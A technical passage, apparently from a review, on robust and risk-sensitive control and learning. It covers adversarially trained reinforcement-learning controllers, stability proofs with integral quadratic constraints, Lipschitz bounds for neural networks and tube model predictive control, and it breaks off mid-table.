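Recent work often specifies a set of noise distributions instead of a penalty. In distributionally robust LQG, the designer minimises the average cost under the worst distribution within a stated distance of the nominal one. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, 2025) proves that if the nominal noise is Gaussian, a linear controller remains optimal and the worst noise is also Gaussian, with zero mean. This holds for several measures of distance, including relative entropy, and for problems without a time limit.

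Relative entropy works poorly when the nominal distribution is a list of recorded samples, because any smooth distribution is then infinitely far from it. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, ask how much a controller designed this way loses compared with one designed for the true distribution. If the set has radius ρ and contains the true distribution, the relative excess cost is at most

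2α²ρ(2β + ρ)

where β is the largest standard deviation of the sampled noise in any direction, and 1/α is the smallest standard deviation of the true noise. With both equal to 1, a radius of 0.01 costs at most 4 per cent and a radius of 0.1 at most 42 per cent.

In a simulation of a plant with two states over five time steps, a small radius reduced the true cost when there were 50 or 100 noise samples, because it kept the optimiser from relying on chance patterns in the data. With many more samples, any increase in the radius raised the cost. Coarse-ID control showed a similar pattern.

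The theory needs far more data than the simulations did. The required number of samples grows like 1/ε^d, where ε is the acceptable excess cost and d is the number of random quantities. Here d is 14, so halving ε multiplies the requirement by about 16,000.

These designs also assume that the plant is known exactly and that the noise comes from outside the system. Designing for the worst Gaussian noise in the set still produces an LQG controller, so engineers have to check its stability margins.

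### Estimating an exponential from samples

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a controller by trial and error, using rewards instead of a known model. An exponential objective is attractive here because it needs no explicit uncertainty set, but it is hard to estimate. Suppose a controller's cost is 1 in 99.9 per cent of runs and 21 in the rest. Its average cost is 1.02, and its risk-sensitive cost with θ = 1 is 7.3. A sample of 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no high-cost run, which gives an estimate of 1. If the sample contains one, the estimate is about 11.8.

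Discounting is another difficulty because it gives later rewards less weight. The stakes shrink over time, so the best policy becomes less cautious as a run goes on. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) therefore uses a different formulation, which applies the exponential at each step, and gives algorithms that provably converge to a fixed policy for it. It is unclear how well that policy does on the original objective.

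*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) adds mechanisms that stabilise the estimates, and reports risk-averse policies with high returns on complex continuous tasks.

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential average with a bound based on the same duality. It scales the risk parameter by the mean and variance of a risk-neutral policy's returns, which partly answers the objection about units. On a grid with a cliff along one edge, the risk-averse agent stayed furthest from the cliff and took 17.0 steps on average, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral agent.

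They also trained share portfolios on data from 2013 to 2019, chose settings on 2020 and tested them on 2021 to 2023:

| Method | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, risk-neutral | −90% | 130% |
| Exponential, mild risk aversion | +22% | 23% |
| Exponential, medium risk aversion | +24% | 13% |
| Exponential, strong risk aversion | +46% | 25% |
| Conditional value at risk | +47% | 19% |

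Conditional value at risk is the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. On both measures, this method beat the mildly risk-averse setting, which had done best among the exponential ones in 2020. As risk aversion increased, the largest fall shrank and then grew again, although Jonnalagadda and colleagues argue that their single parameter gives smooth control over risk. (The falls are not compounded, so they can exceed 100 per cent.)

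It is also unclear how much these results are due to the exponential objective. According to the paper's analysis, when the learned model of the next state is exact, the algorithm computes an ordinary average reward plus a term for how unpredictable that state is. Training a second learner to play the opponent also avoids the exponential average.

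## Does training against an adversary make a learned controller robust?

Engineers can solve the H-infinity game against the wind with Riccati equations because the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. They can't do this for a walking robot, but a computer can train both the controller and its adversary by trial and error in a simulator. Learned controllers, also called policies, often withstand more disturbance when trained against an adversary than when trained alone. But this training doesn't guarantee anything about disturbances that the adversary never found, and it can make the loop unstable even on simple linear plants.

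### An actor and a disturber

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning. Learning on a real machine is slow, so engineers often train a controller on a model. Random noise represents the model's errors poorly, because these errors can be strongly correlated. Morimoto and Doya instead let an opponent, called the disturber, choose the errors.

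In the version that Morimoto and Doya presented at a conference in 2000, the learner receives at each moment

q = r + γ²w²

where r is the ordinary reward and w is the disturbance. A "critic" estimates the total future q from each state. The "actor" chooses the control input to raise this total, and the disturber chooses w to lower it. The second term is the price of disturbance from the H-infinity game. Both players add small random variations to their choices. When the result is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards the variation it has just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own.

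Morimoto and Doya first tried the method on a pendulum close to upright, where a linear model is accurate. The critic's estimates converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, and the actor and disturber came close to the strategies computed from that solution. Learning had to start from a stabilising controller.

The second task, swinging the pendulum up, is strongly nonlinear. An ordinary controller and the robust one both trained on a pendulum with a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The ordinary controller needed fewer swings on that pendulum. When the weight rose to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller could swing the pendulum up.

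### Training two neural networks in turn

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to larger neural networks and simulated robots. Their adversary pushes on chosen points of the robot, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. It receives no penalty for pushing, but its force has a fixed limit. The method assumes that modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, higher friction acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion.

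The training alternates between the two networks:

1. Start both networks with random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulation, and adjust the controller to increase its reward. Repeat this for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the controller fixed, and adjust the adversary in the same way to reduce the controller's reward.
4. Return to step 2 until training converges.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a controller that always faces the same one may learn to counter only the patterns of force that adversary applies. The limit on the adversary's force sets the difficulty. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very high limit, the controller can never do its task.

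Pinto and colleagues used five simulated tasks. For each one they trained 50 controllers with an adversary and 50 without, all from different random starts. Both groups used the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation. The table shows the average reward of the best controller from each group when nothing disturbs it:

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Trained alone | Trained with adversary |
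|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running on two legs ("half-cheetah") | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimming | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopping on one leg | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walking on two legs | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best adversarially trained controller was better at running and walking but slightly worse at swimming and hopping. Averaged over all 50 controllers, adversarial training gave higher rewards on all four of the harder tasks.

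The adversary learned some attacks that are not obvious. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to stay under the pole, and risked running out of track. A push in the opposite direction would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues then tested robustness by training a new adversary against each finished controller, and the adversarially trained controllers coped better than the ordinary ones. In a second test, they changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground. The ordinary controllers lost much of their reward when friction changed, and the adversarially trained ones did better at most combinations of mass and friction. The second test is stronger evidence, because the disturbances used in training did not include these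 changes. But the adversarially trained controllers were also better on average with no disturbance, so part of their advantage may come from more reliable learning.

### Finding attacks and ruling them out

For the cart, solving the H-infinity game gives both the opponent's best strategy and a guarantee that covers every other wind.

A trained adversary's best attack gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, just as a destabilising Δ gives a lower bound on μ. A guarantee needs an upper bound. If an adversary finds no damaging attack, either none exists or the adversary is weak, perhaps because its training stalled or its network is too small. A low score is consistent with both. Even for Morimoto and Doya's linear pendulum, the proof of robustness comes from the Riccati equation, not from the training that reproduced its solution.

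The two networks may also never reach a saddle point, where neither can gain by changing its own strategy. Pinto and colleagues note that finding one exactly takes too much computation, so they train the networks in turn and hope to get close.

### How alternating training can destabilise the loop

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar examined alternating training on linear plants with quadratic costs, where the right answer is known. They gave both players exact gradients, so sampling errors could not cause any failure. They found two ways the training can make the loop unstable.

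The cart without its delay shows both. Let the controller command u = −kx and the adversary blow with w = lx, away from the target. The loop is stable as long as k is greater than l. If the cart starts at a distance of 1, the cost from the H-infinity game is

J = (1 + k² − γ²l²) / (2(k − l))

With γ = 1.25, the saddle point is at k = 1.67 and l = 1.07. Suppose the players take turns, and each trains until it can no longer improve:

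| Starting k | Adversary's response | Controller's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises l to 1 | None | Unstable |
| 2 | l = 1.11 | k = 1.66 | Approaches the saddle point |
| 3 | l = 1.39 | Lowers k to 1.39 | Unstable |

The first row starts from the LQR controller, which is stable and optimal without wind. Its worst-case gain is 1.41, higher than γ. A stronger wind therefore always increases the adversary's reward by more than its penalty, so the adversary raises l until the loop becomes unstable.

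In the third row, the controller's worst-case gain is only 1.05, so the adversary's best response is finite. But training the controller against this fixed response makes the loop unstable. J subtracts the adversary's penalty, which grows with the cart's distance from the target. At l = 1.39 the penalty is so large that the controller can keep lowering J by letting the cart drift further.

Zhang, Hu and Başar use a plant that moves in discrete steps:

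xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ, with uₜ = −Kxₜ

At K = −4.6, the deviation shrinks to 63 per cent of its previous size at each step with no adversary, but training the adversary leads directly to instability. At K = −6.6, the adversary's training converges, but the controller's next round of training destabilises the loop, however small the training steps are.

They also prove that a modified scheme works. The initial controller must keep the H-infinity norm from disturbance to cost below γ, which is stricter than requiring stability. The adversary then trains to convergence, the controller takes one small step, and the adversary trains again. Because the controller never takes more than one step against the same adversary, it cannot exploit an outdated one, as it does in the third row. The norm stays below γ throughout, and the controller converges to the saddle point.

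In simulations, having the controller and adversary take one step each also usually worked if the initial controller met the condition. Some versions with several adversary steps per controller step failed even when it did. If the initial controller doesn't meet the condition, the engineer can first adjust it to reduce its H-infinity norm. The controller that started at K = −4.6 converged after this adjustment.

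Linear plants are the easiest case, so an alternating scheme that can fail on them needs some additional condition to be guaranteed to work. The linear results do not show that the controllers trained in 2017 were unstable, because those experiments limited the adversary's force and used nonlinear robots.

### Gradient steps that keep the bound

A controller for a linear plant can also be trained without a separately trained adversary, because a Riccati equation gives the adversary's best response to any controller. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, study policy gradient methods, which improve a controller by repeatedly adjusting its coefficients to reduce an objective. Here the objective is an upper bound on the H2 norm, and the H-infinity norm must stay below γ. Risk-sensitive control is a special case of this problem.

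For ordinary LQR, stability is easy to maintain during training. The cost rises to infinity at the edge of the stable region, so a small enough step that lowers the cost cannot cross it. With an H-infinity requirement, the cost can stay finite right up to the limit. On the cart, the norm is below 1.25 only if k is above 1.33. The matching risk-sensitive cost is 1.67 at the best k and 2.08 just above the limit, but infinite just below it. In general, a step can lower the cost and still cross the limit.

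Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that two methods, the natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, never cross the limit if their step sizes are small enough. The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient to remove a factor that depends on how the disturbed states are distributed. Gauss–Newton also corrects for the curvature of the cost. On the cart, a full Gauss–Newton step sets the new k equal to the risk-sensitive cost of the old one. Starting from k = 3, successive steps give 2.17, 1.78, 1.68 and 1.67. Since no controller has a cost below 1.67, no full step can take k near the limit of 1.33.

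Both methods also converge to the best controller, even though the problem is not convex. The proof requires a linear plant, full measurement of the state and an initial controller that already satisfies the bound, so an engineer without such a controller has to find one another way. Zhang, Hu and Başar could not establish whether the ordinary policy gradient keeps the bound.

The basic methods use the plant's equations, but *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) develops a version that doesn't need them. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the link between risk-sensitive and robust control in the other direction, replacing the exponential cost, which is hard to estimate from samples, with a game against an adversary. It studies convergence in the linear-quadratic case.

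### Keeping the adversary in check

Researchers have looked for practical ways to limit the adversary when training controllers for nonlinear robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it. An adversary that is too strong can disrupt training and even leave the controller less robust. They address this with a constraint taken from robust control. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns the controller together with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that demonstrates stability because it keeps decreasing as the system settles. In simulation, the resulting controller kept a pole balanced on a cart after impulses four to six times as large as the controller's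 maximum input, while the methods it was compared with almost always failed.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested adversarial training on a real robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. In simulation, their adversary could distort the robot's sensor readings and terrain map, alter its commands, and change the strength of its motors, each within a set limit. Training also penalized the adversary for every time step in which it attacked, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable. In one run, it did not attack on flat ground but attacked as the robot approached a flight of stairs, which made the robot fall.

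They compared this with domain randomisation, which draws perturbations at random during training. Both methods used the same kinds of perturbation and the same size limits. In simulation, controllers trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4 per cent of runs under random perturbations but in none under the learned attacks. Adversarially trained controllers succeeded in 95.7 per cent of runs under the learned attacks, the kind of perturbation they had trained on.

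Real ground is a better test of what happens outside the training set. The robot crossed each terrain 20 times with each controller:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all five terrains, the adversarially trained controller succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, and the controller trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 64. With 20 attempts per controller on each terrain, the differences on slopes and stairs are probably not due to chance, but any one of the other three could be. In a 48-second dance, the adversarially trained controller finished, while the one trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds.

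The controller's performance depended on the adversary's penalty for attacking. When the adversary attacked all the time, the controller became too cautious, and when the training perturbations were strong, it did worse on undisturbed ground than the controller trained with domain randomisation. When the penalty was too high, the adversary rarely attacked and the controller learned little from it.

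In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) restrain the adversary by changing its objective to maximising the ratio of the controller's total cost to the total squared force. Pushing harder then raises the ratio only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. The ratio resembles the one in the definition of the H-infinity norm, but it is measured against one adversary rather than the worst possible one, and Lee and Lee stress that it gives no formal guarantee.

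Their main task was to balance two linked poles on a cart in simulation. During training, the adversary could push the upper pole with a force of up to 5 units. Lee and Lee then removed it and applied a constant force instead. They trained each method from 20 random starts and compared the new method with six others, including the 2017 scheme and training with random forces:

| Constant force | Cost, new method | Cost, best of the others | Runs that ended in a fall, new method |
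|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | 78% |

The new method was clearly better within the training range. At a force of 6, just outside that range, most of its runs ended in a fall, and its advantage over the 2017 scheme was barely larger than chance would explain. Even the results inside the range are weak evidence about the worst case, because a constant force is not the worst disturbance of its size. The large gap at zero force suggests that, as in 2017, some of the benefit comes from better learning.

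The new method had no clear advantage with a single pole, which is easier to balance. The 2017 scheme had a lower average cost under the largest force, and domain randomisation had a lower worst-case cost when the masses changed.

Lee and Lee also changed the masses of the two linked poles without applying any force. The new method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations, although its adversary had never changed a mass. In the ninth, where the lower pole had half its normal mass and the upper pole had twice its normal mass, the new method's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method whose adversary sometimes replaces the controller's commands with its own.

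## Can robust control tools certify learning algorithms and neural networks?

Training against an adversary can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Robust control can sometimes rule one out if engineers can split the system into a linear part they know exactly and a block they know only roughly. Many learning algorithms and neural networks can be split this way. The resulting proofs cover some optimisation algorithms with any number of variables, but only fairly small neural networks.

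### Integral quadratic constraints

The small-gain theorem describes the uncertain block Δ only by its size. Engineers often know more than that. A saturating actuator never pushes in the wrong direction, for example, and a larger command never makes it push less. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) expresses this kind of knowledge as an inequality between the signal v that enters the block and the signal u that leaves it:

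∫ z(ω)\* Π(ω) z(ω) dω ≥ 0

Here z(ω) stacks the Fourier transforms of v and u, which give each signal's content at frequency ω, and the matrix Π expresses the known property. The inequality must hold for every v of finite energy. If Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inequality means that u has at most as much energy as v, which is the bound in the small-gain theorem.

Vladimir Yakubovich introduced the idea in the Soviet Union. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, combined it with Western work on robustness, and their 1997 journal version became the standard reference. They consider a stable linear system G connected in a ring with Δ, and prove that the ring is stable if three conditions hold:

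1. The ring has a well-defined response when Δ is multiplied by any number from 0 to 1.
2. Each of these scaled-down blocks satisfies the IQC.
3. At every frequency, the input and output of G violate the inequality by at least a fixed margin.

No signal can sustain itself around the feedback loop, because passing through Δ would require it to satisfy the inequality and passing through G would require it to violate it. The first two conditions allow the proof to start with Δ set to zero and increase it gradually.

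A standard result turns the third condition into a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition on a matrix, like the one that gives the scaling D in the bound on μ. If a block satisfies several IQCs, the computer combines them in a weighted sum and searches for the best weights.

Megretski and Rantzer show the value of extra constraints on a loop with a saturating actuator and controller gain k:

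| Known property of the actuator | Gains proved stable |
|---|---|
| Output is never larger than the input | Below 1.37 |
| Output also has the same sign as the input | Below 8.12 |
| Relation between them also stays fixed over time | Below 8.90 |
| Output also never falls as the input rises, and is symmetric | All positive gains |

The loop is the same in every row, so the limits in the first three rows are due entirely to conservatism.

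The last row uses a property called slope restriction. A function φ is slope-restricted between α and β if a straight line through any two points on its graph has a slope in that range. For any two inputs, let Δv be the difference between them and Δφ the difference between the outputs. Then

(Δφ − αΔv)(βΔv − Δφ) ≥ 0

because neither factor can be negative when Δv is positive, and neither can be positive when Δv is negative. Saturation satisfies this with α = 0 and β = 1, and so do the common activation functions in neural networks.

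### Gradient descent as a feedback loop

Developers train most machine learning models by minimising a function f that measures error. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly stepping downhill:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ)

The gradient ∇f is the slope of f at the current point, and α is the step size. This is a feedback loop much like the cart's. The position x is the running total of past moves, and each move depends on the current position. If α is too large, x overshoots the minimum by more each time.

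Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, treat the gradient as the uncertain block. They assume that the curvature of f, the rate at which its slope changes, lies between two positive numbers m and L. The gradient is then slope-restricted between m and L. If e is the distance from the minimum and g is the gradient there,

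(g − me)(Le − g) ≥ 0

Take m = 1, L = 10 and α = 2/11. After one step the distance is e − 2g/11, and its square is

e² − (4/11)eg + (4/121)g²

The constraint expands to 11eg − 10e² − g² ≥ 0. Adding 4/121 times this non-negative quantity cancels the terms in eg and g², which leaves

(new distance)² ≤ (81/121)e²

The error therefore shrinks to at most 9/11 of its previous size at each step, and to below 2 per cent of its initial size after 20 steps. In larger problems, a computer solves the LMI to find multipliers like 4/121. The same proof works for any number of variables, with inner products in place of ordinary products, so the LMI stays the same size. Lessard and colleagues report that solving a typical LMI takes less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop. The guarantee holds even if f changes at every step, as long as its minimum stays in the same place and its curvature stays within the bounds.

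The step size of 2/11 gives the fastest guaranteed convergence, but its gain margin is only 1.1. If the computed gradient is more than 10 per cent too large, x may move away from the minimum. With a step size of 1/10, the error shrinks only to 9/10 of its previous value at each step, but the gain margin is 2, or 6 decibels. The margin at the fastest step size shrinks as the range of curvatures widens. Lessard and colleagues find that with this step size, an error of 1 per cent in the gradient can prevent convergence once L is more than 100 times m.

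### The heavy-ball method

In 1964 Boris Polyak proposed the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum by repeating part of the previous move:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

On quadratic functions the gradient is linear, so linear algebra gives the best values of α and β. For curvatures between 1 and 25, these are 1/9 and 4/9. In the long run, each step then multiplies the error by about 2/3, compared with 12/13 for gradient descent with its best step size. To reduce the error a thousandfold, the heavy-ball method needs about 17 steps and gradient descent about 86.

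When Lessard and colleagues allowed functions that were not quadratic, their LMI certified this tuning only if L was less than about 18 times m. A failed LMI does not prove that an algorithm fails, because the constraints may simply be too loose. But it suggested where to look for a counterexample, and they found one with a single variable:

| Range of x | Gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 25x | 25 |
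| 1 to 2 | x + 24 | 1 |
| Above 2 | 25x − 24 | 25 |

The minimum is at zero. Starting from x = 3.3, the heavy-ball method with the values above settles into a cycle through 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12, so it never converges to the minimum.

This resembles LQG, where a calculation on a linear model also gave the best possible design for that model but no guarantee when the real system differed. Both designs also rely on memory. The Kalman filter predicts the effect of past commands from a fixed model, and momentum carries past moves into a region where the curvature may have changed. The comparison is limited, though, because gradient descent also gets its best step size from quadratics, yet it keeps the same guaranteed rate on all functions within the curvature bounds.

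Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) prove in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* that every choice of α and β either loses the speed advantage on quadratics or fails to converge on some other function within the curvature bounds. Their counterexamples have two variables. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) prove the same for functions of one variable in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, and a computer has checked their main arguments in the proof language Lean.

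Nesterov's accelerated method also uses momentum, but it computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one, and it converges quickly on all these functions. Using IQCs, Lessard and colleagues proved a slightly better rate for it than Nesterov had. They also searched over algorithms with three adjustable numbers and found some that tolerate more gradient error than Nesterov's method and converge faster than gradient descent.

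All these results require a function with a single valley and known curvature bounds. The error functions of neural networks generally have neither, so the guarantees do not cover the training of large models.

### Bounding how fast a network's output can change

Engineers can also use slope restriction to analyse a trained network. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so researchers look for upper bounds. The simplest bound is the product of each layer's largest amplification, but it is usually far too high because successive layers rarely amplify the same signals most.

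Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues developed a better bound, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). LipSDP keeps the weights exact and replaces each activation function with the slope constraint with α = 0 and β = 1. A semidefinite program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to an LMI, then finds the smallest bound that follows from the constraints. Parrilo explains in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (2019) that such programs are central to robust control because there are few other ways to prove properties of functions of many variables.

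The two-neuron function from the discussion of network verification shows what the method gains and loses:

h(x) = max(0, x) − ½ max(0, 2x)

It is always zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is zero. The methods give these bounds:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' amplifications | 2.5 |
| LipSDP with one multiplier per layer | 1.25 |
| LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron | 1 |

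The last bound is the best possible if each neuron's slope can take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. Both neurons switch on at x = 0, so their effects always cancel, but the constraints do not include this.

On networks with five hidden layers that recognise handwritten digits, the bounds with one multiplier per neuron were tighter than those from two earlier methods. The computing times on a nine-core processor were:

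| Network | Per neuron | Per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 500 hidden layers, 50,000 neurons | 708 s | 216 s |

In the first two rows, a network with three times as many neurons takes about 26 times as long to analyse. The largest network was feasible only because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds together. This also multiplies the errors in the bounds, so if each of the 100 pieces had a bound 10 per cent too high, the final bound would be about 14,000 times too high.

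*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids this loss. Each layer connects directly only to its neighbours, so most entries of the large matrix are zero, and the single large constraint can be split into an equivalent set of smaller ones. The saving in computation grows with the network's depth. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents the 2019 program in its discussion of convex relaxation.

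The network with 50,000 neurons has about five million weights, so a frontier model with a trillion parameters is 200,000 times larger. LipSDP also assumes that each activation function acts on one number at a time, but the attention layers in a transformer, the design behind most language models, multiply signals by one another. The slope of a product grows with the signals, so bounding it also requires a limit on how large the signals can be.

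### What a Lipschitz bound guarantees

Suppose a network classifies images by giving each class a score and choosing the highest. Fazlyab and colleagues show that if the best score leads the next by d and the Lipschitz constant is at most L, the choice cannot change unless the input moves by more than

d / (√2 L)

With d = 2 and L = 10, this distance is 0.14. For a 28-by-28-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, the guarantee covers a change of 0.14 in one pixel or 0.005 in every pixel.

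The guarantee holds for every change of that size, including ones no attacker has thought of. But it does not show that the original classification was right. A network that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless, like a controller that is perfectly robust because it is switched off. In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, training for robustness lowered the Lipschitz bound, but pushing it further also lowered accuracy.

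Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can greatly change many brightness values without changing what the photograph shows. Two requests to a language model may differ by a single "not" and require opposite answers. Two long requests may also mean the same thing despite having no words in common. A bound on how fast the output changes cannot establish that a reply is true or harmless.

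### Neural networks inside a feedback loop

A Lipschitz bound is more directly useful for a neural network controller, because it limits the controller's gain and engineers can use it in the small-gain test. But a gain limit is not enough to guarantee stability when the plant is unstable, because any such limit also allows a controller that does nothing, and a pendulum balanced upright falls over without control. The slope range from 0 to 1 has the same weakness, because a slope of zero switches a neuron off.

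Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, solve this by proving stability only near the upright position. Their controller has two layers of 32 neurons, about 1,100 weights in all, and learned to balance a simulated pendulum by reinforcement learning. Its neurons use the tanh function, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out for large inputs. The proof has four steps:

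1. Assume that the input to every neuron in the first layer stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and calculate the resulting range for the second layer.
2. Find tighter constraints for these ranges. In the first layer, the output of each neuron is then between 0.997 and 1 times its input.
3. Search for a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx decreases at every time step, where x contains the pendulum's angle and speed.
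4. Require that the assumption in step 1 holds everywhere inside the ellipse V ≤ 1.

If the pendulum starts inside the ellipse, V decreases, so the pendulum stays inside and the assumption remains true. It therefore returns to upright from anywhere in the ellipse. A wider range in step 1 allows a larger ellipse but loosens the constraints, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the best.

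The pendulum is nonlinear too, because gravity pulls it over with a torque proportional to the sine of its angle. Yin and colleagues put the difference between the angle and its sine into an uncertain block. Up to 42 degrees from upright, this difference is at most 8.7 per cent of the angle. They describe the motor's torque limit similarly. A second version of the theorem also allows for delays and neglected dynamics in the plant. Yin and colleagues apply it to keeping a car in its lane when the actuator is uncertain.

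This is a full robust control guarantee for a learned controller, but the plant has only two states and sensors measure both. The ellipse may also be much smaller than the region from which the pendulum would actually recover. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses similar local constraints to design controllers for loops that contain neural networks, and also acknowledges that the constraints add conservatism.

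### Networks that are stable by construction

Engineers can avoid checking a network after training by choosing a form that cannot be unstable. A very simple model with memory shows how:

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ

The model is stable if a lies between −1 and 1. If the designer writes a = tanh(θ) and trains θ instead of a, every value of θ gives a stable model, so the training algorithm doesn't need to constrain θ.

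Revay, Wang and Manchester do this for a much richer class in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). These networks have a state x that carries information from one time step to the next, and neurons whose outputs w can depend on each other within a single step:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + b
wₜ = σ(C₁xₜ + D₁₁wₜ + D₁₂uₜ + c)

Since w appears on both sides of the second equation, the computer has to solve for w at each step, and the solution is the "equilibrium" in the name.

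They build in a property called contraction. If two copies of a contracting network start in different states and receive the same inputs, their states converge, so the effect of a wrong starting state dies away. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) derives an LMI on the weights that ensures contraction when the activation functions are slope-restricted. The LMI also ensures that the equation for w has a solution. Revay and colleagues calculate the weights from free parameters so that the LMI always holds, and can also build in a bound on the network's gain. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) addresses how to reduce the dimension of the state without losing these properties.

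A network that is stable on its own can still form an unstable loop with a plant, as the proportional controller with k = 20 does on the real cart. To prove that the loop is stable, engineers need a model of the plant and a bound on the model's errors.

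## Can a system that relies on a learned model be kept within hard limits?

A stable control loop can still break a limit on its way to the target. For example, a robot arm may hit someone before it settles in the right place. If engineers have a valid bound on the error of the arm's model, they can plan with the model and leave a margin large enough to cover the error. This works even when the model is a neural network, but the bound then comes largely from data and may fail where data are scarce.

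### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) includes limits directly in its planning. At each time step, a computer measures the state and uses the model to find the sequence of inputs for the next N steps that minimizes an objective function while keeping every predicted state and input within its limits. The last predicted state must also lie in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The computer applies only the first input, then plans again at the next step.

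Each plan treats the model as exact. Take the plant

x⁺ = x + u + w

where x⁺ is the next state. The model predicts x + u, and w is an unknown error of at most 0.1 in either direction. The limits are |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5. Suppose that the plant is most profitable at x = 1. A planner that ignores w holds the state there, and the first unfavourable error pushes it over the limit. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues note that when states have hard limits, the built-in robustness of ordinary MPC can be arbitrarily small or absent.

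The planner could look for a single sequence of inputs that keeps the system within the limits for every possible sequence of errors. But without correction the errors add up, and after ten steps the state may be 1.0 away from its prediction. That error estimate is too pessimistic, because the controller will measure the state and correct it along the way. The planner could instead work out the best correction for every possible future state, but for most plants this takes far too much computation.

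### A tube around the plan

In 2005 David Mayne, María Seron and Saša Raković published a compromise that optimises the plan but fixes the rule for corrections. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, calls it rigid tube MPC. The plan consists of nominal states z and nominal inputs v, which follow the model exactly, so z⁺ = z + v. The controller then adds a correction proportional to the distance between the real state and the plan:

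u = v − 0.5(x − z)

The deviation e = x − z follows

e⁺ = 0.5e + w

If e is at most 0.2, the next deviation is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so a state that starts within 0.2 of the plan stays within 0.2 of it. This band around the plan is the tube. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, use the same plant, with a larger error, to show how much the correction helps. For an error of 0.1, the largest deviations are:

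| Steps ahead | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
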